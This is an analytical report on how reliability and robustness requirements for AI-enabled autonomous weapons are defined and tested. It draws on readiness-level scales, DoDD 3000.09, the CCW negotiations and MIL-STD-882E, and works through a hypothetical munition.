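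A readiness level would not have revealed this gap, because a crew is not a critical technology and so has no level. Army testers also treated soldiers' performance as a support issue, separate from the system's performance. The example munition depends on a similar assumption if its safety case relies on an operator to call off a dive on an ambulance. To check the assumption, testers would have to make the classifier choose wrong targets during a realistic mission and count how often operators stopped the attack in time.

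The evidence on causes is limited. The Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong, and Hawley, a specialist in human performance, was looking for human causes. Even so, both recommended giving operators more control. The problems also continued after the war. In a 2006 test of upgraded Patriot software, Hawley's team found that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the upgrade mostly did not address the problems with operators' performance and training.

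### A score for the whole system

Sauser and colleagues tried to fill the gap in the scale by grading connections as well as components. They rate each pair of connected technologies on an integration readiness level from 1 to 9. At level 1, engineers have identified an interface. By level 3, the two technologies can exchange data that both can interpret, and by level 4, engineers can check that the data arrive unaltered. Level 6 includes labels for units of measurement, which might have prevented the loss of the Mars orbiter. At level 7, engineers have verified and validated the connection, and at level 9, it has worked in real missions.

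In an earlier study, members of the same research group applied this scale to past space programmes, including the Mars orbiter and the Ariane 5 rocket, and concluded that the scale would have highlighted weak connections. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because anyone grading a well-known failure afterwards already knows where to look for weaknesses.

The system readiness level (SRL) combines the two sets of grades. The method divides every grade by 9, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. It then puts the technology levels in a column, [TRL], and the integration levels (IRLs) in a square table, [IRL], which has a row and a column for each technology. A technology's connection to itself counts as 1, and a pair with no connection counts as 0. Matrix multiplication gives a column of results:

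[SRL] = [IRL] × [TRL]

For technology *i* in a system with *n* technologies, this means:

SRLᵢ = (IRLᵢ₁ × TRL₁) + (IRLᵢ₂ × TRL₂) + … + (IRLᵢₙ × TRLₙ)

Each result is then divided by the number of connections the technology has, including the one to itself. The average of these scores is the SRL for the whole system. Sauser and colleagues suggest that a score of 0.60 to 0.79 fits a system in full development, and 0.80 to 0.89 a system in production.

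Kujawski, a systems engineer at the Naval Postgraduate School, tried the formula on three components at technology levels 9, 6 and 6. To apply his numbers to the example munition, let the components be a proven autopilot, the classifier and the datalink. Engineers have only identified an interface between the autopilot and the classifier (integration level 1). They have verified and validated the connection between the classifier and the datalink (level 7). The autopilot and the datalink have no direct connection.

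| Component | Sum of products | Connections, including itself | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | (1 × 1) + (1/9 × 6/9) + 0 = 1.07 | 2 | 0.54 |
| Classifier | (1/9 × 1) + (1 × 6/9) + (7/9 × 6/9) = 1.30 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Datalink | 0 + (7/9 × 6/9) + (1 × 6/9) = 1.19 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Whole system (average) | | | 0.52 |

Kujawski then added a level 9 connection between the autopilot and the datalink, which in the munition might let the operator's commands reach the autopilot directly. This raises the system's score to 0.58, although the classifier still cannot steer the munition. The datalink's own score rises to 0.73, above the 0.67 that its technology level alone would give. Strictly, the definitions do not allow a level 9 connection to a level 6 technology, but a level 8 connection has much the same effect, with scores of 0.56 for the system and 0.69 for the datalink.

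His more basic objection is that the formula multiplies ordinal grades, as if level 6 really were two-thirds of level 9. Its rankings therefore depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose two systems each have two technologies, and all the connections are equally mature. The formula then ranks the systems by the sum of their technology levels, so one with levels 9 and 4 (total 13) beats one with levels 6 and 6 (total 12). If level 6 had the value 6.8 instead, the nine levels would still be in the same order, but the system with two sixes would win with a total of 13.6.

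Sauser and colleagues acknowledged that using ordinal data was a "core limitation". They compared their method to a student's grade point average, which also turns ordinal grades into numbers. Kujawski replied that a grade point average does not multiply grades, and that a programme with a weak critical technology should not advance because of high scores elsewhere. In *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, Kujawski (2013) called the matrix operations "meaningless" and reported that several major defence programmes had adopted the SRL without adequate scrutiny.

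Programmes have used the SRL, but there is little evidence that it predicts success. In a 2010 email to Kujawski, Sauser wrote that it was working well for customers as a management tool and offered to put him in touch with them. According to Kujawski, Sauser did not provide the contacts when asked. Even if customers were satisfied, that would not show that systems with higher scores fail less often. The main example in the 2009 paper used invented grades for a real Navy system, and the researchers were still validating the match between scores and acquisition phases. They had also changed the value for unconnected pairs from 9 to 0 because the higher value inflated the results.

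The integration grades are useful even without the formula. One technology in the Navy example was at level 9, but both of its connections were only at level 5, a weakness that a list of technology levels would not have shown. Kujawski suggested reporting the lowest technology level and the lowest integration level side by side. For the munition these are 6 and 1, so an official can see at once that some connection barely exists. He conceded that the two numbers give no estimate of the time or money needed to fix it. Engineers also have to judge each grade, and neither number includes an error rate.

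### Scales for machine learning and autonomy

Lavin and colleagues designed a separate set of readiness levels for machine learning, from 0 to 9. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) summarises them. At level 4, developers try the software on representative data and report figures that matter to users, such as the number of false positives. At level 7, a team with expertise beyond machine learning integrates the software into a larger system and tests it for specific uses. Level 8 adds stress tests and sometimes a trial in which the software processes real data but nobody acts on its output ("shadow mode"). At level 9, the software is in service and continuously monitored.

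If developers change the system in response to monitoring or user feedback, it returns to level 7 on this scale. A classifier that its developer retrained every month for this reason would go back to level 7 each time and need new tests before returning to service. A new enemy net would trigger this rule only after someone had noticed the problem and changed the software. That may take a long time with a munition that destroys itself, because the pictures from a failed attack are lost unless the radio link was working. The summary by Hobbs and colleagues includes no results from weapons programmes. It also leaves a panel of stakeholders to decide whether the software is ready to deploy, without setting an acceptable number of false positives.

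Hobbs and colleagues proposed their own scale for spacecraft, developed by a group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office. It grades autonomy and trust separately, each from 1 to 9. The autonomy grade covers the evidence that the software behaves correctly, how well it fits its environment, the quality of its code and how it interacts with operators. Level 9 requires successful missions in more than one programme, which is stricter than the Pentagon's scale. The software may have run-time assurance, a simple, separately verified monitor that overrides it when it is about to cross a safety limit.

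The trust grade starts with the designer's opinion at level 1 and adds the opinions of testers at level 3 and operators at level 5. At level 8, an operator finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable in a range of conditions, including some known to cause errors. At level 9, the whole community of operators must accept and understand it. Hobbs and colleagues call a combination of high trust and low autonomy readiness overconfidence. Patriot's crews would come close to this, since they trusted software with known faults. But they would not have earned a high trust grade, because the scale requires operators to understand the system as well as accept it.

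The scale's only worked example is a hypothetical spacecraft that learns to dock with another, and Hobbs and colleagues ask readers to report real uses, "whether successful or problematic". Some definitions also need work. The description of the code at autonomy level 7 repeats the phrase "early prototypes" from level 3, although level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards, so an assessor would have to ignore that line. The scale does not specify how many operators must find a system acceptable at levels below 9, or how testers should measure operators' understanding.

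Browne, an Air Force test pilot and programme manager, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, wrote their AI Readiness Framework specifically for military systems. It adds five criteria to the usual stages of development:

| Criterion | What it would mean for the example munition |
|---|---|
| Alignment | The munition stays out of no-strike zones and does not seek targets outside its authorisation |
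| Justified confidence | Tests in varied and hostile conditions show how often the classifier errs, and officials accept that risk for a lethal weapon |
| Governance | The programme records each version of the classifier, monitors it in service and makes named people responsible |
| Data readiness | The photographs cover the terrain, seasons and disguises that the munition will meet |
| Human readiness | Operators know when the classifier is likely to fail and have practised stopping an attack |

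A system must reach a minimum standard on every criterion, so good documentation cannot make up for poor photographs. This avoids the averaging that Kujawski criticised. If the army expected to meet tanks under nets, the classifier would fail on data readiness however well it scored on open farmland. The human readiness criterion would also cover the assumption about operators that the Army never tested on Patriot.

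Browne and Bailey argue that programmes could apply the framework now, using existing test facilities, simulators and training courses. They recommend pilot programmes and an independent team of evaluators, but report no trial on a real system. They accept that much would depend on judgement. They call alignment partly a "normative judgment", and admit that assessments of human readiness can be subjective and that a governance process can turn into box-checking. In an urgent case, a commander could deploy a system that only partly met one criterion, provided the shortfall was known. The framework also sets no maximum error rate. Browne and Bailey give the example of an AI system that is wrong 5% of the time in ideal conditions, and leave decision-makers to judge whether that is tolerable for the mission. For the example munition, the army would have to decide how many tractors in every thousand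 it may mistake for a tank before anyone could pass or fail it.

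## What do policies mean by "robust"?

DoDD 3000.09 does not set a maximum error rate either. It requires testing, training and doctrine to provide "sufficient confidence" that autonomous weapons are "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". The glossary does not define "robust" on its own, but it defines failure and explains what minimising it means, so most of the standard's meaning comes from those two definitions.

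### What counts as a failure

The Department of Defense defines failure broadly, as any "actual or perceived" loss or degradation of an intended function, or any inability to perform "as intended or designed". The causes it lists include malfunctions, coding errors, human error, confusing controls, jamming, decoys, supply chain sabotage and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

Under this definition, a developer cannot excuse a mistake by blaming the enemy or the operator. If the example munition attacks an inflatable tank, it has failed, even if its classifier behaved exactly as it was trained to. It has also failed if it attacks an armoured ambulance because the requirement specified "armoured vehicles", since it performed as designed but not as intended. Patriot likewise failed when its crew shot down the Tornado, regardless of how investigators divided the blame.

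Nobody can test a weapon against every cause on the list, because some situations will be unanticipated. The directive narrows the task a little by requiring weapons to function against adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". Nets and inflatable tanks clearly qualify because they are cheap. A paint pattern designed to fool a particular classifier is harder to judge. The enemy might need a captured munition to design one, so the pattern could be impracticable when a war begins but routine a month later.

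### What level of risk is acceptable?

The directive defines minimising failure as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. The addition is sensible, because a munition that never attacked anything would have no military use.

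However, this definition turns robustness into a trade-off. Suppose the example munition's developer tests two classifier settings on 100 tanks and 10,000 tractors. The munition attacks 60 tanks and 1 tractor with the cautious setting, and 90 tanks and 10 tractors with the bolder one. If the mission requires the army to destroy 80 of the tanks, only the bolder setting can meet that requirement, and officials must then decide whether attacking 10 tractors is acceptable. The definition doesn't cover what to do if no setting meets the mission's objectives at an acceptable risk.

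It also does not name the person who decides what is acceptable. The three senior reviewers in effect make that judgment when they approve a weapon, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation makes a similar one for the weapons that office oversees. None of them can accept an attack that the law of war forbids. Within that limit, what is acceptable also depends on the commander, because an unintended engagement includes collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and "commander's intent". If a munition destroys a tank and the barn beside it, the loss of the barn might count as an unintended engagement under one commander but not under another. Testers therefore cannot always count unintended engagements from a video of the trial alone.

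The choice of measure can change the result even more. Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft made up 18% of US engagements but about 0.005% of all coalition flights. An official could cite the second figure and Patriot's success against ballistic missiles to argue that it is sufficiently robust, or cite the first to argue that it is not. The directive does not specify which rate to use. It also provides no common scale for consequences, so reviewers have no set way to compare a weapon that makes rare but terrible mistakes with one that makes frequent minor ones.

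Whether a level of risk is acceptable may also depend on the alternatives. Instead of using the example munition, the army could use artillery, require an operator to approve each dive, or not attack the tanks. Suppose artillery would destroy three farm vehicles while stopping an enemy column, and the munition would destroy five. Artillery looks better if the objective is only to stop the column. But if the objective also rules out exposing a gun crew to return fire, artillery is no longer an option, and destroying five vehicles may seem acceptable. Whoever writes the mission objectives therefore has a lot of influence over whether the weapon counts as robust.

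### Robust AI and the principle of reliability

The directive has a separate requirement for weapons that contain AI. The military services must design them to use "robust AI", so that the weapons hold up in real conditions and when an enemy tries to attack or deceive the software. The glossary refers readers to the department's 2022 Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway for the definition of robust AI. Testers, however, check the AI only against its design requirements.

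Robust AI and a robust weapon are different things. The example munition's classifier could meet a design requirement written for open farmland, yet the munition could still attack the wrong vehicles in a wood. Conversely, a munition with a mediocre classifier might seldom hit the wrong object if it flew to its safe point whenever the camera picture looked unlike the training photographs. It would also fail to attack many tanks, so whether it was robust enough would depend on the mission.

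AI in weapons must also follow the department's five ethical principles, which the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020. One of them, reliability, requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and makes its safety, security and effectiveness "subject to testing and assurance within those defined uses" throughout its life. The principle requires testing but sets no minimum result, and it lets a programme limit its tests to the uses it has defined. If the army defines the munition's use as attacking undisguised vehicles on farmland, a programme could follow the principle without testing the munition against nets. Limiting the uses helps only if commanders keep to them. The directive does require commanders to use weapons in a manner consistent with their testing, but an enemy with nets still has reason to use them.

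America's allies use similar language. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, also call for well-defined uses and for testing within them, but they refer to the "robustness" of AI where the Pentagon refers to its effectiveness. Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, implements the ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022. The British reliability principle requires systems to perform as expected within acceptable limits, and officials to review those limits regularly, particularly when a system learns or moves to a new setting. Regular review would help with a classifier that its developer retrains every month. But neither the NATO nor the British principle gives a figure, and "acceptable" raises the same questions as the Pentagon's wording.

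### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The US standard sounded stricter before 2023. The 2012 directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated and were sufficiently robust. Since 2023, testing and training have had to "provide sufficient confidence" of this. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive and is now at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called the new wording "a softer requirement" in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

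He is right about the wording, but the practical difference may be small. No finite number of trials can ensure that a weapon will work against an enemy who can try something new, so officials who approved weapons under the old text must also have settled for some degree of confidence. The new phrase at least makes this explicit. Section 3 also still uses the old verb, introducing the testing duties as measures "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated and are sufficiently robust to minimise failures. That sentence weakens any argument that the department has lowered the standard.

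Other changes in 2023 made the directive stricter. The 2012 version limited how long an engagement could last, and Scharre points out that the new one added a geographic limit. It also made clear that a substantially modified weapon needs a new approval, and it required monitoring after fielding for changes that call for more tests. Scharre saw the monitoring as a response to AI's brittleness, its tendency to fail when conditions change.

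The directive requires *sufficient* confidence that a weapon is *sufficiently* robust to reduce risk to an *acceptable* level, and officials have to set all three quantities. Engineers often express confidence as a number, for example 90% confidence that a munition attacks fewer than one tractor in every thousand. The directive specifies neither the confidence level nor the error rate, so a programme could reasonably claim compliance with a short trial and a low error rate, or with a long trial and a higher error rate.

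### The thresholds that officials are supposed to set

The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work to set "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous functions in weapons. Scharre expected this new duty to help determine how safe and reliable an autonomous weapon must be to win approval.

How much the thresholds help depends on details that the directive leaves out. They appear in a paragraph on priorities for research and development, alongside new methods of testing. That paragraph sets no deadline and does not require the department to publish the thresholds. The rules for the two senior reviews do not mention them, so the reviewers could approve a weapon that fell below one without breaking any rule in that section. A threshold could still have a strong influence inside the Pentagon, especially if the under secretary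 insisted on it, since the under secretary takes part in the first review. Outsiders could not tell whether it did unless the department published it.

The same under secretary oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI, but for AI, the under secretary and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) must together write such requirements for carrying out the ethical principles and the 2022 pathway. In the example munition, the non-AI requirements would cover the autopilot and the fuze. The autopilot might be required to stay within 50 metres of a planned route in a given wind, and engineers know how to write and check such a requirement.

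The classifier falls under the second duty, which starts from principles such as reliability and takes more steps to turn into a test. Officials would have to turn "explicit, well-defined uses" into a list of places, seasons, vehicles and disguises, then choose an error rate for each. The CDAO also issues policy on how to define such requirements. Many of these choices will still fall to the staff of individual programmes, because only they know what their weapon is for.

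### The wording in the treaty talks

Governments have had a similar argument in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons they consider indiscriminate or excessively harmful. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a phrase.

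The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) would prohibit using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It calls on governments to test weapons, including in realistic simulations, so that users understand what the weapons can and cannot do, but it does not require the weapons to be reliable or robust.

Anticipating a weapon's effects is different from having a robust weapon. Suppose tests show that the example munition mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles when the sun is low, and almost never at other times. A commander who knows this can launch at noon. Another munition might make half as many mistakes overall, but with no pattern that anyone can find. It would cause fewer unintended engagements, which is the criterion in the American definition, but its users would be less able to anticipate and limit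 its effects.

By July 2026 the draft had become more demanding. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote for the experts' last session, describes the new text. Governments would have to ensure that the functions that identify, select and engage targets were "adequately predictable and reliable", and to test weapons in "realistic and variable" environments. The ICRC urged governments to keep these requirements, arguing that they made human control meaningful and, together with the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate, gave practical force to the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

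Delegations could not agree on what the words meant. On 3 September, the group's chair acknowledged that some governments did not accept certain terms in one paragraph, apparently the one on predictability and reliability, as agreed legal terms or as having a shared interpretation. The chair kept the terms and added an explanation, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In another United Nations transcript, Australia's delegate recognised that several governments cared about words such as "predictable", but said it was difficult to use terms that have "separate technical meanings".

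The chair also tried to make the paragraph more precise. According to a third United Nations transcript, the chair explained while presenting one revision that the word "adequate" had been removed because it was ambiguous, and that the paragraph now required a weapon's effects to be predictable as well as its operation. But the paragraph is still ambiguous without that word. No weapon is perfectly reliable, so a rule that weapons must simply be "reliable" is either impossible to meet or leaves each government to decide how reliable a weapon must be.

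The experts adopted their final text in the early hours of 5 September. It no longer referred to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The organisation blamed Russia, the United States and other governments for weakening the text, but did not attribute this deletion to any one of them. The text still affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricted weapons that cannot comply. Türkiye said it understood the text to create no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

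The United States already requires its own forces to test autonomous weapons for reliability, so its position in Geneva probably had more to do with who makes the rules than with whether weapons should be reliable. The United States and Russia both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The American delegate also told the group that its text should clearly separate existing legal principles from everything else. The law of war has no express reliability standard for weapons, so a government that wanted that separation could object to the July wording without objecting to reliability itself.

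The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which drew on Reuters. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Because the experts have two more years, the deleted words could return by 2028. Even the July draft had no numbers, so governments that restored its exact wording would still have to decide what was adequate.

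### Does the standard need a number?

The case for open wording is that autonomous weapons differ too much for a single numerical limit. Suppose the Pentagon allowed no more than one unintended engagement in every 1,000 attacks. That limit might be too strict for a gun that defends a warship in mid-ocean, because few civilians are nearby and the crew can die if the gun fires too late. An army might launch thousands of the example munition over farmland, where the same limit would allow several unintended engagements in a single campaign. The directive deals with this by requiring plans to test each weapon to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement.

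Officials have other practical reasons to be cautious about setting numerical requirements. They may not know what error rate is achievable until a developer has built and tested something. A required number gives developers an incentive to meet it by testing on easy pictures. Publishing the number could also help opponents. If the Pentagon announced that it would accept a munition that attacked one decoy in five, opponents would know that decoys were worth buying.

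These are good reasons not to have one public number for every weapon, but weaker reasons for a programme to have no number at all. The army could set a limit for the example munition based on its warhead and intended use, keep the figure secret, and specify the disguises and weather in which the munition must meet it. The directive assumes that officials can set minimum thresholds, so it evidently does not treat the variety of weapons as making numbers impossible.

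Critics of open wording exaggerate when they argue that nobody can fail a standard that has no threshold. The senior reviewers can refuse a weapon, and the directive's flow chart then ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." If the example munition attacked its own launch vehicle in half of its trials, no official could honestly call it sufficiently robust. Some of the requirements are also clear without a number. A munition that leaves its search area and attacks without further operator input has broken the rule on geographic limits.

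The criticism is much stronger for intermediate results. Suppose the munition flies past 400 tractors in a trial and dives on two of them. One group of reviewers might approve it for thinly populated country and another might refuse it, without either misreading the directive. By then the army has paid for the development and may want the weapon badly. If nobody set a limit before the trial, reviewers can choose one that the result meets. The phrase is easier to apply after an accident. In 2004, after a Patriot battery had shot down a Tornado and killed its crew, a British minister told Parliament that Patriot's rules of engagement had been "not sufficiently robust".

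Setting a limit for each weapon before its trials would answer this criticism and still allow different weapons to meet different standards. The limit could turn out to be wrong. For example, the army may have good military reasons to relax a limit of one tractor in 1,000 if the best classifier anyone can build attacks one in 500. But an official would then have to sign a document that raises the permitted number of mistakes and gives a reason, which is harder than finding a test result acceptable. The people who write the limit also have to specify what the munition will fly past in the trials, because the limit means little if the only tractors tested are bright red and parked in empty fields.

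## How can robustness become a testable requirement?

A limit on mistakes is of little use until testers know what counts as a mistake and where to look for one. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, subjective or impossible to test. Its example is a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything else. If engineers write "the arm shall not contact objects", they also forbid the arm to touch the tool. If they list the objects to avoid, the list will omit any they didn't anticipate. If they leave out the detail, the designer learns almost nothing about what the arm has to do.

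The phrase "sufficiently robust" has the last of these faults. A programme can correct this by first identifying the harm it wants to prevent, then deciding what evidence would show it has succeeded.

### Deriving a requirement for the example munition

The army wants to avoid killing people or destroying property that it never meant to attack. It defines a non-target as any person, vehicle or building except an enemy armoured fighting vehicle. This wording protects armoured ambulances and friendly tanks, which the earlier wording, "armoured vehicles", did not. Any strike on a non-target counts as an engagement, whatever the munition was aiming at. Decoys and wrecks have a separate limit, because striking an inflatable tank in an empty field wastes a munition but kills no one.

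Several failures could make the munition hit the wrong target. The classifier might score a tractor above the threshold. The autopilot might steer by an old image and hit the car beside the tank. Jamming of satellite navigation might carry the munition out of its search area, or an operator might draw the area in the wrong place. Listing these failures keeps the programme from assuming that the weapon is safe because its classifier is good.

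The army limits the operating envelope to farmland between May and September, with the sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon, visibility of at least 3 kilometres, wind below 12 metres a second and no more than 300 civilian vehicles along any one flight. A narrower envelope would make the requirement easier to meet, but commanders could use the munition less often.

Within those limits, disturbances such as haze, dust, low sun and a dirty lens can degrade the image. The enemy can use nets, decoys and jamming, and farmers can park unfamiliar machines or cover haystacks with tarpaulins. The list will be incomplete because engineers can't foresee every scenario. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes full knowledge of future scenarios as "effectively impossible" when the requirements are written.

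The programme could count mistakes per tractor, per hour or per launch. Even a low error rate per tractor can cause many mistaken strikes if each flight passes hundreds of tractors, so the army counts mistakes per activation, which lasts from launch until the munition strikes something or makes itself safe. This is closer to what a commander needs to know before launching.

**The threshold.** Suppose artillery doing the same job hits a non-target in one mission out of 500, and the army decides that the munition must be at least twice as good. The limit is then 1 in 1,000 activations. Engineers divide it among the possible failures:

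| Failure | Permitted non-target engagements per 10,000 activations |
|---|---|
| Classifier mistakes a non-target for a tank | 6 |
| Munition misses a tank and hits something else | 2 |
| Munition leaves the search area | 1 |
| All other causes, including operator error | 1 |
| Total | 10 |

The chance that at least one of these failures occurs cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, so a munition that stays within the limit in every row also stays within the total. The classifier's limit of 6 failures in 10,000 activations is demanding because, at 300 civilian vehicles per activation, it allows no more than one mistake per 500,000 vehicles. If no classifier can achieve that, the army can respond before paying for the full trials by shortening the flights, adding a heat-sensing camera, keeping the munition away from busy farmland or requiring an operator to approve each dive.

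A munition with a high error rate can pass a short test by luck. The army therefore asks for 95% confidence, which means that if the true error rate is above 1 in 1,000, the munition must have no more than a 5% chance of passing. The confidence level and the threshold together determine how many trials the army needs.

The trials must use the software version the army will field. Simulated flights count as evidence only in conditions where engineers have compared the simulator with real flights. Testers who do not work for the developer choose the objects on the ground, including some not on the list of disturbances.

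The programme can now write the requirement in one sentence:

> Within the operating envelope, the probability that the munition engages a non-target shall be at most 1 in 1,000 per activation, shown at 95% confidence.

The requirement also needs to define how often each condition occurs in the trials, because a probability "within the envelope" is an average over many conditions. Suppose the munition hits a non-target in 1 of every 20 flights when the sun is low, and never at other times. If only 1% of the trials take place in low sun, the average is 1 in 2,000 and the munition passes. The army should therefore fix the mix of conditions in advance and add a looser limit, perhaps 1 in 100, that applies to each condition separately.

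### Measures of robustness

The requirement produces a pass or a fail, but engineers also need to know what makes the munition fail and how narrowly it passed or failed. They can use several more technical measures to find this out during design.

The simplest is the average fall in performance across a set of disturbances. If *A₀* is the score in good conditions and *A₁* to *Aₙ* are the scores under *n* disturbances, then:

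average fall = A₀ − (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ) / n

Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of tanks in clear conditions, 88% in haze, 80% in low sun and 54% under nets. The average under disturbance is 74%, a fall of 16 percentage points. This average hides the 36-point fall under nets and treats the three disturbances as equally common. If the army expects haze in 60% of disturbed flights, low sun in 30% and nets in 10%, the weighted fall is only about 8 points. A poor classifier can also do well on this measure, since one that recognises half the tanks in all conditions has a fall of zero. Engineers should report the original scores alongside the fall.

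Worst-case accuracy is a stricter measure. Engineers set a limit, written ε, on how far anyone may alter a picture, and count a picture as correct only if the classifier gets it right after every permitted alteration:

A(ε) = (1/N) × Σᵢ min c(xᵢ + δ), over all alterations δ no larger than ε

Here *N* is the number of pictures, *xᵢ* is one of them, and *c* is 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. Suppose engineers have 100 pictures of tractors, and the classifier correctly rejects 98 of them. They then let a search program change the brightness of each pixel by up to 4 steps on a scale of 255. The program finds alterations that make the classifier label 30 of the 98 tractors "armoured vehicles", so worst-case accuracy is at most 68%, and lower if the search missed any. A mathematical proof might guarantee that no permitted alteration can change the answer for 50 of those 98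 pictures, in which case worst-case accuracy would be between 50% and 68%.

This measure helps engineers compare two versions of a classifier, but it is harder to relate to the battlefield. A net or a tarpaulin changes far more of the picture than the limit allows, so a good score is little evidence that the classifier can handle either. A bad score also doesn't show how often the classifier will err over farmland, because ordinary haze rarely alters the picture in the most damaging way.

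Other rules concern behaviour over time. Engineers can write them in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually", and calculate the margin by which a flight obeys them. Suppose the munition must always stay at least 50 metres from a hospital. If *d(t)* is its distance at time *t*, the margin is:

margin = the smallest value of d(t) − 50 during the flight

If the munition's recorded distances are 120, 80 and 65 metres, they exceed the 50-metre minimum by 70, 30 and 15 metres. The margin is the smallest of these differences, 15 metres. A negative margin would mean that the munition had broken the rule. For a rule that something must eventually happen, engineers take the largest value instead of the smallest, because one success is enough.

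A margin gives engineers more information than a pass. If software changes cut the typical margin from 15 metres to 2, they have a warning before any flight fails. However, the calculation covers only the recorded moments. At 60 metres a second, with one reading each second, the munition could have come within 42.5 metres of the hospital between the last two readings and moved away again. With ten readings a second, it could come only about 3 metres closer than the nearest reading.

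None of these measures gives the probability in the written requirement. If a programme replaced the requirement with "worst-case accuracy of 70%", testers could check it, but no one could tell a commander from that figure how many farmers the system would put at risk.

### Severity, probability and software control

The US Department of Defense already has a general method for grading such risks, set out in *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. It applies to hardware and software throughout a system's life. A programme identifies each hazard, grades the severity of the accident it could cause, and combines that grade with the accident's probability.

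The severity grades run from negligible to catastrophic. An accident that could kill someone is catastrophic, as is one that could cost $10 million or more. A dive on an occupied tractor therefore belongs in the top grade. For catastrophic accidents, the risk levels are:

| Probability | In the life of one item | Across the whole fleet | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to occur often | Continuous | High |
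| Probable | Several times | Frequent | High |
| Occasional | Likely at some time | Several times | High |
| Remote | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | Serious |
| Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it may not happen | Unlikely but possible | Medium |

The two descriptions of probability can lead to different risk levels for the example munition. Each munition flies once, so at the limit of 1 in 1,000 an accident is unlikely in the life of one item, which makes the probability "remote" and the risk serious. But if the army launches 5,000 munitions, it should expect about five accidents. That fits "several times" across the fleet, which makes the probability "occasional" and the risk high. Under the standard, numerical data are preferable where they exist and programmes must document their numerical definitions, so officials should check which description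 a programme has used. In the standard, "improbable" generally means less than one in a million. To bring the risk down to medium on that definition, the munition would have to make 1,000 times fewer mistakes than the requirement allows.

The Department of Defense does not rely on probability alone for software. The standard describes the probability that a software function will fail as "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out using historical data for it. Programmes must also consider how much control the software has over the hardware. This produces an index that sets the minimum amount of analysis and testing:

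| Category of software control | A version of the example munition | Minimum work when an accident could kill |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: no assured way to detect a fault and intervene safely | It dives without approval, and the radio link may be jammed | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; run in-depth safety tests |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to intervene | A separate monitor can stop the dive | The same |
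| Redundant fault tolerant: something else must complete the command, with several independent safeguards | An operator must approve each dive, with other checks behind the operator | The same, without analysis of the code |
| Influential: the software informs decisions only | It marks possible tanks on a map | Analyse requirements and architecture; run in-depth safety tests |

"Semi-autonomous" has a different meaning here than in DoDD 3000.09, where it depends on who selects the target. If a programme leaves out work required for either of the first two versions, it must record the software's contribution as a high risk. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of that risk. However, the index does not measure risk, and doing the work does not prove that the software is safe.

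These rules fit the munition's autopilot better than its classifier. An engineer can read the autopilot's code and find the line that commands a turn. But most of a trained classifier's behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training, and reading them will not reveal how the classifier will label a tarpaulin. The safety tests therefore have to provide much of the assurance that code analysis would provide for ordinary code.

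The standard also ranks ways to reduce risk. Removing the hazard through design comes first, followed by changes that make an accident less likely or less severe, safety devices, warnings, and finally training and procedures. For accidents that could kill, programmes should avoid relying on training and procedures alone. A smaller warhead or an automatic block on dives near buildings would therefore be better than telling operators to watch for ambulances. The Army gave Patriot crews a similar role to those operators in 2003, when it assumed they would catch the software's mistakes.

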